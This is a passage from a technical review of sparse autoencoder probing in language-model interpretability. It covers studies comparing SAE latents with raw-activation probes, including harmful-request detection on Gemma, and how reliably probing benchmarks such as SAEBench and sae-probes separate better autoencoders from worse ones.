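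The latent arguably works as it should, since the training task was to detect an English phrase and the latent detects that phrase. But its failure on French is evidence that a near-perfect score and a fitting description don't guarantee that a latent will represent the concept in other text. The failure is weaker evidence about broader concepts, for which a model may have a latent that works across languages.

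### How pooling changed the result

Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments. When they instead took each latent's maximum over the whole text, as Bricken and colleagues did, the SAE win rate on a random sample of tasks rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

But the baselines still used only one token. Bricken and colleagues had also max-pooled raw activations, which works poorly, so Kantamneni and colleagues added a raw-activation probe with attention pooling. When they used validation AUC to choose between the last token and pooling for both kinds of probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

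These percentages come from a small number of tasks. The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three win rates match 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. So the 2.2% is one task rather than two or three of the full 113. The table below shows some of the AUCs for an SAE with an L0 of 408.

| Task | Raw, last token | Latents, maximum | Raw, attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
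| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Places in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Sad tweets | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Digestive diseases | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Entailment, "neither" class | 0.856 | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| Average of all 46 tasks | 0.934 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

On hate speech, Manhattan and sad tweets, the latents do better than raw activations only if the comparison leaves out attention pooling. On entertainment news and digestive diseases, they do better even with it included. Averaged over the 46 tasks, latents with maximum pooling do worse than even the last-token baseline, because they lose by a lot on tasks such as entailment. The increase in the win rate to 19.6% doesn't reflect these losses, since a win rate measures how often a method wins and ignores the size of its wins and losses.

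### What the positive reports compared

Bricken and colleagues, who reported a positive result, also used a shifted test set, for which they translated prompts into several languages, including Korean and Hebrew, and encoded some in base64. On these prompts, the latent classifier had an AUC of 0.96 and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a larger gap than on the untranslated prompts.

This seems to contradict the "living room" result, but the experiments differ. Requests for dangerous biological information cover a broad topic, whereas "living room" is a specific two-word phrase. Bricken and colleagues also trained their SAE on data that was 90% biology, so it probably had many latents for the subject. Kantamneni and colleagues used the same general-purpose SAEs for everything from tweets to court phrases. Training an SAE for one domain may well be worth it for an important classifier, though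 a raw-activation probe doesn't require an SAE at all.

In the same note, Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on the residual, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to copy (the $\varepsilon$ in the equation above), and gave its predictions to the latent classifier as an extra input. With this input, the latent classifier matched raw activations where it had done worse before. The residual alone also did about as well as the latents or the raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty makes latents' values too small, which leaves some of every concept in the residual. If so, the concept can be read from the residual as well as the latents, and a good score on the latents doesn't show that the SAE has separated the concept from everything else.

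Bricken and colleagues also trained decision trees, which are easier to follow than a weighted sum. Trees on latents beat trees on raw activations but did worse than logistic regression. Someone who has to explain each decision might accept a lower score to get a short tree with three meaningful latents, but a win rate based on AUC doesn't measure how easy a probe is to explain.

Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported broader success with SAE probes on safety-related datasets. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, that study pooled latents over all tokens, set each latent to 1 if its value exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and gave the probe every latent in the SAE. Its baselines used only a single token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied the same threshold after maximum pooling, their SAE probes got worse. The advantage could instead come from pooling, from using all the latents or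 from the choice of datasets. A probe on every latent is no longer sparse, so its success isn't evidence that a few latents capture the concept.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tried one practical task, detecting whether a user's request to a chat model is harmful. They used 4,046 texts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 from other datasets for testing. The test set included harmful requests disguised in ways not found in the training set, as well as harmless requests that look harmful.

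Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they probed layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, but they used the version trained for chat. A dense linear probe was almost perfect, even on the shifted test set. The best single latent did worse. Probes with five or more latents came close to the dense probe, but a small gap usually remained. The gap was larger on the shifted texts than on texts like the training data, which was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

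They checked whether flaws in the SAEs explained the gap. The SAEs had been trained on ordinary text rather than conversations, so they trained them further on the model's own chat responses. This improved the best single latent considerably, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' finding that training an SAE on more biology data helped, but the SAE probes still did worse than the dense probe. Probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation were also slightly worse than probes on the activation itself, so lost information explains part of the gap.

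Max-pooling over all tokens was only slightly better here than reading one fixed token, the marker that closes the user's turn. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model collects information about harm at that marker, which would explain why they didn't see the benefit that Bricken and colleagues did.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, so the test could show SAEs doing worse but hardly better, and it covered only one concept. Still, the team had chosen the task because they thought SAEs might do well on it, and the result contributed to their decision to move away from SAE research for the time being. They stress that other factors also mattered, including other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour.

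### Would perfect latents make better probes?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to judging the quality of SAEs by these results. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, sparse probes on its latents might not generalize much better than dense probes. The experiments test the hypothesis that classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs.

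Even with a perfect SAE, a sparse probe on its latents can do worse than a dense probe on raw activations. Suppose a harmful request always involves either violence or fraud, harmless requests involve neither, and the SAE has a flawless latent for each. In the training data, 90% of the harmful requests involve violence and 10% involve fraud. A 1-sparse probe selects the violence latent and has an AUC of 0.95 on texts with the same mix. If only 30% of the harmful requests in a shifted test set involve violence, its AUC drops to 0.65. A dense probe that has learned both directions still scores 1.0. A probe on both latents would too, but a label that covers 200 kinds of harm would need far more latents than a sparse probe allows.

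Perfect latents can also make shortcuts easier to find. If all the harmless training texts happen to be questions, a perfect SAE has a clean latent for question marks. A rule that picks the latent with the largest difference between the classes will select it, even though it is irrelevant, because the rule measures only that difference.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that SAEs should be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. If linear probes work and SAEs don't, he argued, that counts against SAEs whatever the reason. He would have accepted a slightly worse SAE probe, but a clear gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts. Either the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a concept, or the SAE failed to learn it.

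The reply is a convincing argument for starting with a dense probe when someone needs a classifier. It is a weaker argument about whether latents match the model's concepts, because the example above produces a gap even though its latents match perfectly. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. They suggest testing this on models trained to play board games, where researchers know more about what the features should be.

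A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* gave the 113-task experiment's use of a single layer for all tasks as another reason. If the model represents a concept with one clear direction at layer 12 but only as a scattered mixture at layer 20, a dense probe at layer 20 can combine the fragments, while a 16-sparse probe can't. The commenter proposed adding every method at a range of layers to the quiver. One respondent agreed in principle but doubted that it would make much difference. Nobody in the exchange had results that settled the question, though the experiment would be simple to run.

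Another reader of the DeepMind post questioned the labels, since a model's notion of harm may differ somewhat from that of the people who built the datasets. A latent that exactly captures the model's notion would then do worse than a dense probe, which can be trained to fit the dataset's notion. The reader proposed predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would better test whether latents capture the model's concepts, and it would also be useful in practice.

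Marks thinks a fairer test of interpretability is to let a person decide which latents a classifier may use. He had earlier worked on an example with biographies from *Bias in Bios*, in which a profession classifier had learned to rely on gender. The researchers removed the gender-related latents without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also works well there, so the task was easier than it had seemed. The experiment with the "living room" latents was a test of this kind, with o1 choosing the latents instead of a person, and it helped only a little.

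### Latents as a tool for finding faults

In these studies, SAEs helped most consistently by revealing unintended differences between datasets, a benefit that the probe's score doesn't measure. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful examples were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before the main experiment, and they doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone.

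Bricken and colleagues found a similar fault in prompts written by a model. Their classifier treated a latent for academic formatting instructions, such as a required word count, as strong evidence that a prompt was harmless. The latent was active on 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of their datasets, and most of those prompts were harmless. When they removed the latent and retrained the classifier, it did worse on most of the model-written datasets but not on the prompts written by people, as one would expect if the formatting was a quirk of the model-written data.

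This success complicates the comparison of scores, because when Smith and colleagues used latents to help clean their dataset, they also improved the dense probe that then outperformed the SAE probes. Without the cleaning, the dense probe might have learned to rely on the question marks and generalized worse.

Raw-activation probes can also reveal such faults, as the punctuation in the AI-text task showed, but they may find only the strongest cue. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that latents were also much easier to work with, because the website Neuronpedia already has descriptions and example texts for them. It also proposes a benchmark that gives people a short time to find faults, on which SAEs might do better.

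Such a benchmark should also include a word-count baseline. A baseline that counted punctuation marks too would have put a large weight on the question mark. It would help less with academic formatting, where the cue is a kind of instruction that can be worded in many ways. A latent that groups those wordings saves the reader from having to spot the pattern.

Smith and colleagues point out that the SAE can come from a different model than the one to be probed, because the fault is in the data. A researcher who wants to probe a large model that has no SAEs could first run the dataset through Gemma 2, read the descriptions of the best latents, and fix the texts before training the probe.

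## Can a probing suite tell a better autoencoder from a worse one?

Researchers use SAEs to find out which concepts a model represents, so they want better SAEs even if SAE probes rarely beat probes on raw activations. Most new SAE designs are small changes to earlier ones, and researchers use probing scores to help decide which changes to keep. This only works if better SAEs reliably score higher.

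### Results by architecture

*SAEBench* compared seven SAE designs at three widths, with L0 ranging from about 20 to 1,000. One of the newer designs, BatchTopK, is a variant of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more than others. Another, the Matryoshka SAE, contains nested dictionaries. For example, the first 2,048 latents are trained to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so are the first 8,192 and the full set. The nesting is meant to keep the early latents general and prevent splitting and absorption.

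Among SAEs with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka design did best on 1-sparse probing at typical values of L0, roughly 40 to 200. But the highest 1-sparse scores came from plain ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, even though ReLU is the oldest of the seven designs and the worst at reconstruction. The best design therefore depends on L0, and *SAEBench* recommends training every design at several values. It also notes that probing scores fall in a narrow range and do little to separate designs, widths or values of L0. Metrics that rely on labelled concepts, including probing, showed quite different patterns on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

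Kantamneni and colleagues ran their 113 tasks on SAEs from the same collection, so their results aren't fully independent of SAEBench's. They counted eight designs because they treated an updated version of the ReLU SAE as separate. For each design, they computed the average test AUC at every L0 and kept the highest average. Newer designs scored slightly higher with 16 latents, but the trend was not statistically significant.

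This is weak evidence that SAEs have not improved. With only eight designs, the correlation between publication date and score would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could easily miss a moderate trend. Every design's result also includes some luck, because the best L0 was chosen by test score. Either the newer designs are hardly better, or the suite is too noisy to show that they are.

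### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin, also a co-author of SAEBench, measured the noise by scoring one finished SAE five times with different random seeds. Because the SAE stayed the same, any difference between the scores had to come from the test. The standard deviation of 1-sparse probing accuracy was 0.009 for SAEBench's own version and 0.001 for sae-probes, the version with 113 tasks.

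These numbers give the smallest difference between two SAEs that one should take seriously. Suppose the SAEs are equally good and each is scored once. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference has a variance of $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If we knew $\sigma$ exactly, 95% of such differences would be smaller than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\,\sigma$. But five runs give only a rough estimate $s$, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from $0.6s$ to $2.9s$. The t-distribution accounts for this by replacing 1.96 with 2.78:

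$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

The threshold is therefore 0.035 for SAEBench's 1-sparse probing and 0.004 for sae-probes. If two SAEs score 0.72 and 0.74, the difference could easily be noise on SAEBench's 1-sparse probing, but it would be five times the threshold on sae-probes.

Chanin repeated the runs on three other SAEs. The first row of the table has the paper's thresholds, and those in the other rows come from the same formula, using the paper's rounded standard deviations.

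| SAE | SAEBench, k = 1 | SAEBench, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65,000 latents | 0.035 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,000 latents | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-2 small, 32,000 latents | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32,000 latents | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

At $k=1$, sae-probes has a large advantage on three of the SAEs and none on the Llama SAE. So researchers can't apply the 0.004 figure to every model, and a careful comparison needs its own repeated runs.

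Some of the noise in SAEBench's 1-sparse score probably comes from choosing the latent. If the only noise came from sampling 1,000 test texts for each of 35 independent tasks, the standard deviation would be about 0.0024, roughly a quarter of the 0.009 that Chanin measured on the first SAE. The tasks share texts, which explains part of the gap. A new sample of training texts can also change which latent has the largest difference of means, and this matters more when the probe uses only that latent ($k=1$) than when it uses five ($k=5$).

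Chanin attributes the lower noise of sae-probes to its larger set of tasks and its better way of choosing the probe's penalty. The paper compares 113 datasets in sae-probes with 5 in SAEBench, which exaggerates the difference in size. SAEBench's 5 datasets supply 35 tasks, and the 113 datasets in sae-probes are individual tasks drawn from 27 sources.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, it becomes

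$$t_{2S-2} \times s \times \sqrt{2/S},$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the value from the t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. This is about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five, or 0.020 and 0.013 for SAEBench's 1-sparse probing. (The paper gives $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which leave out the factor of $\sqrt{2}$ in its own formula.)

### Very different SAEs and close variants

These thresholds cover only the noise from rescoring a trained SAE. Anyone who claims that one design is better than another also has to consider that retraining the same design gives a different SAE.

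Chanin first trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE at L0 values of 50 and 100, and scored them at up to 28 points during training. Both kinds of probing score rose as training went on, as a sensible quality metric should. (Two of SAEBench's other metrics, which delete latents and measure the effect on a probe, got worse with training at some settings.)

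To measure how well each metric separated the four SAEs, Chanin divided the spread of their average scores by the typical fluctuation of one SAE's score between checkpoints, after removing the score's overall trend. A ratio of 1 means that the differences between SAEs are no larger than the fluctuations. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, depending on $k$, and 4.2 at $k=1$ and 2.8 at $k=10$ for SAEBench's probing. For reconstruction error, it was 14.2. So both suites can separate very different SAEs, but each SAE was trained only once, and some of the differences could come from the training run rather than the design.

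The second experiment is closer to what researchers usually do. It compares four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many smaller dictionaries are drawn at each training step, from one to four. Chanin trained each version three times and scored every run at nine checkpoints, then split the variance of the scores into the shares due to differences between versions, between training runs of the same version, and between checkpoints of the same run.

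Each version's average covers only three runs, so the averages will differ somewhat by chance. If the versions were equally good, the variance between their averages would be about a third of the variance between runs. The last column of the table gives this value.

| Metric | Between versions | Between runs | Between checkpoints | Between versions, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
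| sae-probes, k = 2 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| sae-probes, k = 16 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| SAEBench, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAEBench, k = 5 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

SAEBench's probing detects no difference between the versions. Most of the variance in its scores comes from the training run, and the versions differ less than expected by chance. Sae-probes detects a difference at $k=1$ and $k=5$, but hardly any at $k=2$. There is no obvious reason why an SAE's quality should show up with one or five latents but not with two, so these differences are probably close to the smallest the suite can detect.

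Chanin used another test, which counts a share above 0.20 as reliable because a simulation found that pure noise would exceed it less than once in 1,000 experiments. But the simulation treats every checkpoint as independent, and checkpoints from the same run aren't. The table's comparison with chance instead treats each run as a single observation. The results for sae-probes at $k=1$ and $k=5$ hold under both tests.

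On SAEBench's 1-sparse probing, a different version won in each of the three sets of runs, so a researcher who chose a version after training each one once would have picked one that lost in the next set. The same happened with sae-probes at $k=16$. At $k=5$, drawing two smaller dictionaries was best in all three sets. That would happen by chance one time in 16, and drawing one was consistently better on reconstruction error.

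### Synthetic data with known features

Even if a suite reliably separates two SAEs, the higher score might not belong to the better one. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin tested this on artificial activations from SynthSAEBench-16k, which he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. It has 16,384 features, each a random direction, and makes each activation by adding up a few of them at varying strengths. Some features depend on others, just as a text can't be about Korean football without being about football.

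Chanin trained 35 SAEs on these activations, using five designs at seven values of L0. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, enough for only a quarter of the features, and Chanin assumed it would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. An SAE's quality score is the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true features, paired to match as closely as possible. An SAE whose directions exactly match their paired features scores 1.

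Each probing task is to predict whether a certain feature, or a combination such as "A and B", is active. If probing works, SAEs with better directions should score higher on the common features. The rare features serve as a control, since the SAEs mostly have no latents for them. The table gives the rank correlation between probing accuracy and quality, which is 1 if the SAEs rank in the same order on both and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

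| What the task asks about | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| A combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| One rare feature | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| A combination of rare features | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

Probing distinguishes better SAEs from worse ones reasonably well. For single common features, the correlation between probe accuracy and SAE quality drops at $k=16$ because the task is too easy. Almost every SAE has an accuracy above 0.99, although their quality ranges from 0.56 to 0.79. A probe with 16 latents can combine several that each match the feature poorly, so accuracy no longer indicates which SAE has the better directions. For combinations of features, accuracy has more room to improve, and the correlation rises to 0.87.

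Real suites are less saturated on average, with accuracies around 0.8, but some of their tasks are just as easy, which shrinks the average difference between SAEs. If half the tasks in a suite are saturated, an improvement of 0.02 on the other half raises the average by only 0.01.

Some of the correlation may come from L0. In this experiment, the quality of the directions stays level or rises gently as L0 increases, and a higher L0 also tends to improve the probes. Comparing SAEs with the same L0 would be a stricter test. The control is also imperfect. On versions of the artificial data where features are active more often or vary more in strength, the correlation for single rare features rose to about 0.7. A probe can sometimes detect a feature that has no latent of its own through other latents that tend to be active at the same time.

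Probing scores are also a weak guide to a second kind of quality, whether latents are active exactly when their features are. For single common features, the scores' correlations with this measure are 0.31, 0.46 and −0.22. A probe learns its own threshold, so a latent that is often weakly active when it shouldn't be still scores almost as well. Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either kind of quality, which is a lenient standard.

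Ranking SAEs by reconstruction error can fail, even though it separates them much more clearly than probing does. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations made from 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Some features were much more common than others, as in real models. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, so reconstruction error would have rated them about equally good. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

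TopK's advantage may be specific to this artificial setting, because TopK SAEs did not stand out in the researchers' experiments on a real model.

### Shuffled decoders and random encoders

Another way to test a suite is to damage an SAE and see whether the score falls. Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma-2-2B SAE that has about 16,000 latents. One has shuffled decoder directions, so a latent for French might add the direction for football to the reconstructed activation. The other has random weights and a threshold that Chanin tuned to give nearly the same L0 as the original. The table gives the accuracy with five latents.

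| SAE | SAEBench probing | sae-probes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.881 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.745 |

(The scores are comparable only within this table. The SAEBench column uses fewer datasets than usual, and elsewhere the paper gives 0.806 for the same SAE on sae-probes with five latents, without explaining the difference.)

Shuffling the decoder ruins the SAE's copies of activations but leaves the probing scores unchanged, because the probe uses only the latents' values, which the encoder alone determines. This matters a great deal to someone who wants to edit a model by changing a latent, rather than only detect concepts, because the decoder determines what the edit does. On RAVEL, a test in SAEBench that edits facts such as a city's country, shuffling the decoder lowered the score from 0.697 to 0.290. A new design that improved only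 the decoder would not score higher on a probing suite.

Random weights lower the score, but if guessing gives 0.5, the random encoder still achieves about two thirds of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Topics and languages are already easy to read from the language model's activations, and even random directions pick up some of that information. So a new SAE with an accuracy of 0.75 might look like a decent first attempt while being no better than one with random weights.

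On SAEBench's probing, the random encoder scores only 0.114 below a good SAE. By the earlier calculation, the smallest reliable difference for this SAE at $k=5$ is about 0.016, so a single run of the suite could distinguish only about seven levels of quality between the two.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues report what sounds like a contradictory result, that SAEs with random parts match fully trained ones on sparse probing, at 0.69 against 0.72. They trained SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B and held some of the weights at or near their random starting values throughout training. They tested three versions:

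- a frozen decoder, with random directions that never change
- a nearly frozen decoder, where each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point
- a frozen encoder, where training can change the thresholds and the decoder but not the random directions that determine what each latent responds to

The table shows the accuracy of BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on SAEBench's probing tasks, averaged over three training runs. Where the researchers tried two ways of drawing the random directions, the table uses the method from their main results.

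| SAE | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 |
| Nearly frozen decoder | 0.659 | 0.723 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 |

The 0.69 in the headline result is for the SAE with a frozen decoder, at $k=1$. A probe uses only the SAE's encoder, which was fully trained in this case. The score therefore isn't evidence that probing can't recognize random latents, though it may be surprising that an encoder trained to work with random directions becomes good at detecting concepts.

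The frozen encoder is the version comparable to Chanin's random weights. With five latents, the frozen encoder is 0.118 below the trained SAE, and Chanin's random SAE is 0.114 below. The close match is partly luck, because the studies use different SAEs and selections of tasks, but both find a large gap. Across the two designs and three model layers in the main tables of Korznikov and colleagues, the gap for this kind of frozen encoder at $k=5$ ranges from 0.076 to 0.118. They call the frozen encoder "competitive", which seems too generous when random weights already achieve most of the improvement over guessing.

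At $k=1$, the frozen encoder's 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that *SAEBench* reports for probing single coordinates of the residual stream at the same layer. A random latent is about as useful as a raw coordinate, which makes sense because neither has been fitted to the model's concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that such scores come from the size of the dictionary, since some of tens of thousands of random latents will match a concept by chance. A rough calculation shows that this can only be part of the explanation. Suppose the two classes are four standard deviations apart along the best direction, enough for an accuracy of 0.98, and the activations vary equally in all 2,304 dimensions. The closest of 73,728 random directions, the number of latents in their SAEs, has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with the best direction, which gives an accuracy of about 0.57. If the activations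 varied in only 100 dimensions, the cosine similarity would be about 0.43 and the accuracy about 0.80. So a large dictionary helps much more when the activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, as real activations do.

Describing the results as a "match" also leaves out a consistent difference. In all 30 comparisons between a trained SAE and a frozen one in the main tables, the trained SAE has the higher average at both $k=1$ and $k=5$. Korznikov and colleagues found the difference at $k=1$ statistically significant in 21 of them. The comparisons aren't independent, because each trained SAE appears in five, but the differences clearly aren't random.

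Some of the remaining nine may have failed the test only because scores vary so much between training runs. For the fully trained SAE in the table, the standard deviation over three runs at $k=1$ is 0.026, about three times the largest that Chanin measured when rescoring a finished SAE. If both designs in a comparison vary this much, the difference between two averages of three runs has to exceed

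$$2.78 \times 0.026 \times \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.059$$

to be significant in a two-sided test. The gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is half that. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 0.01, a researcher would need about 106 training runs of each design, and Korznikov and colleagues report about 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card for each run. Runs that share a random seed may vary together, which would reduce the number, but few groups are likely to train even ten.

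The nearly frozen decoder explains 79% of the variance in the activations and the fully frozen decoder only 57%, yet the fully frozen decoder has the higher probing score at both values of $k$. This is further evidence that an SAE can reconstruct activations better and still have latents that are worse for probing.

### Are published differences larger than the noise?

Two of the 2026 studies from earlier sections used the 113 tasks, so we can compare their results with Chanin's thresholds. The comparison is rough because the studies report AUC and the thresholds are for accuracy.

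In Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison, single neurons beat single transcoder latents by at least 0.028 in all nine pairings, well above 0.012, the highest threshold for sae-probes in the table. With 16 units, the smallest lead was 0.012, which is at the edge of what a single run can establish. So is the 0.011 lead on Llama 3.1 8B in their second set of averages, since the threshold for the Llama SAE is 0.012. But if the pairings were independent, neurons would win all nine by luck only about once in 500 times, so the direction of the result is more certain than the size of any one lead.

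These thresholds don't account for differences between training runs. Those differences may be small on the 113 tasks, since retraining barely changed the average score of the TopK SAE that Choi, Lim and colleagues tested on Pythia-160M. This fits the Matryoshka experiment, where the training run accounted for 71% of the variance in SAEBench's 1-sparse score but only 8% of the variance in the sae-probes score. But Pythia-160M is a very small model, and at $k=2$ the training run accounted for 34% of the variance in the sae-probes score in the Matryoshka experiment.

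Two SAEs or transcoders with equal scores can also differ in ways that repeated runs would never reveal. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski's two transcoders for Qwen 3 4B had similar AUCs on two-word phrases, but the latents of one were much more likely to respond most strongly to the right phrase. Someone who reads a latent's top examples to learn what it means would have a strong reason to prefer that transcoder.
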